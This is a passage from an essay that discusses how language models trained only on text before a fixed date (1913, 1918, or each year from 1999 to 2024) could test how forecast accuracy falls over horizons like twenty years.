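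The model is also weak by current standards. Its conversational version scored 22.6 on the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. If the model forecast 1950 badly, the reason might be its limited ability rather than how far ahead 1950 was. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues thought they could collect enough old text to train a model as capable as the original ChatGPT, but that model would still be far weaker than the machine the leader consults.

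Other projects offer models with different cutoff dates. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on text from before 1913 and a test of 2,344 events that checks its knowledge and whether any later information leaked into it. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents Polish models trained on text from before 1918, also describes ChronoGPT, a series with a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Researchers could put the same question about 2024 to the 1999, 2014 and 2019 versions and compare their accuracy 25, 10 and 5 years ahead.

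The questions would need as much care as the models. A historian writing questions for 1930 knows which disputes led to war and may include too many of them. A fairer list would draw on questions people raised in newspapers at the time, including those that turned out not to matter. Researchers could ask, for instance, how long each arms-control treaty then in force would last. The list would yield few independent answers, because the Second World War settled so many of the questions at once.

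This is the only one of these checks that could directly score a language model's forecasts over the same time horizon as the leader's treaty. It would show how quickly accuracy falls over twenty years, which would test part of the premise that the new question resembles the scored ones. However, the result would apply to a different, weaker model and to a century in which no government had to decide what to do about AI.
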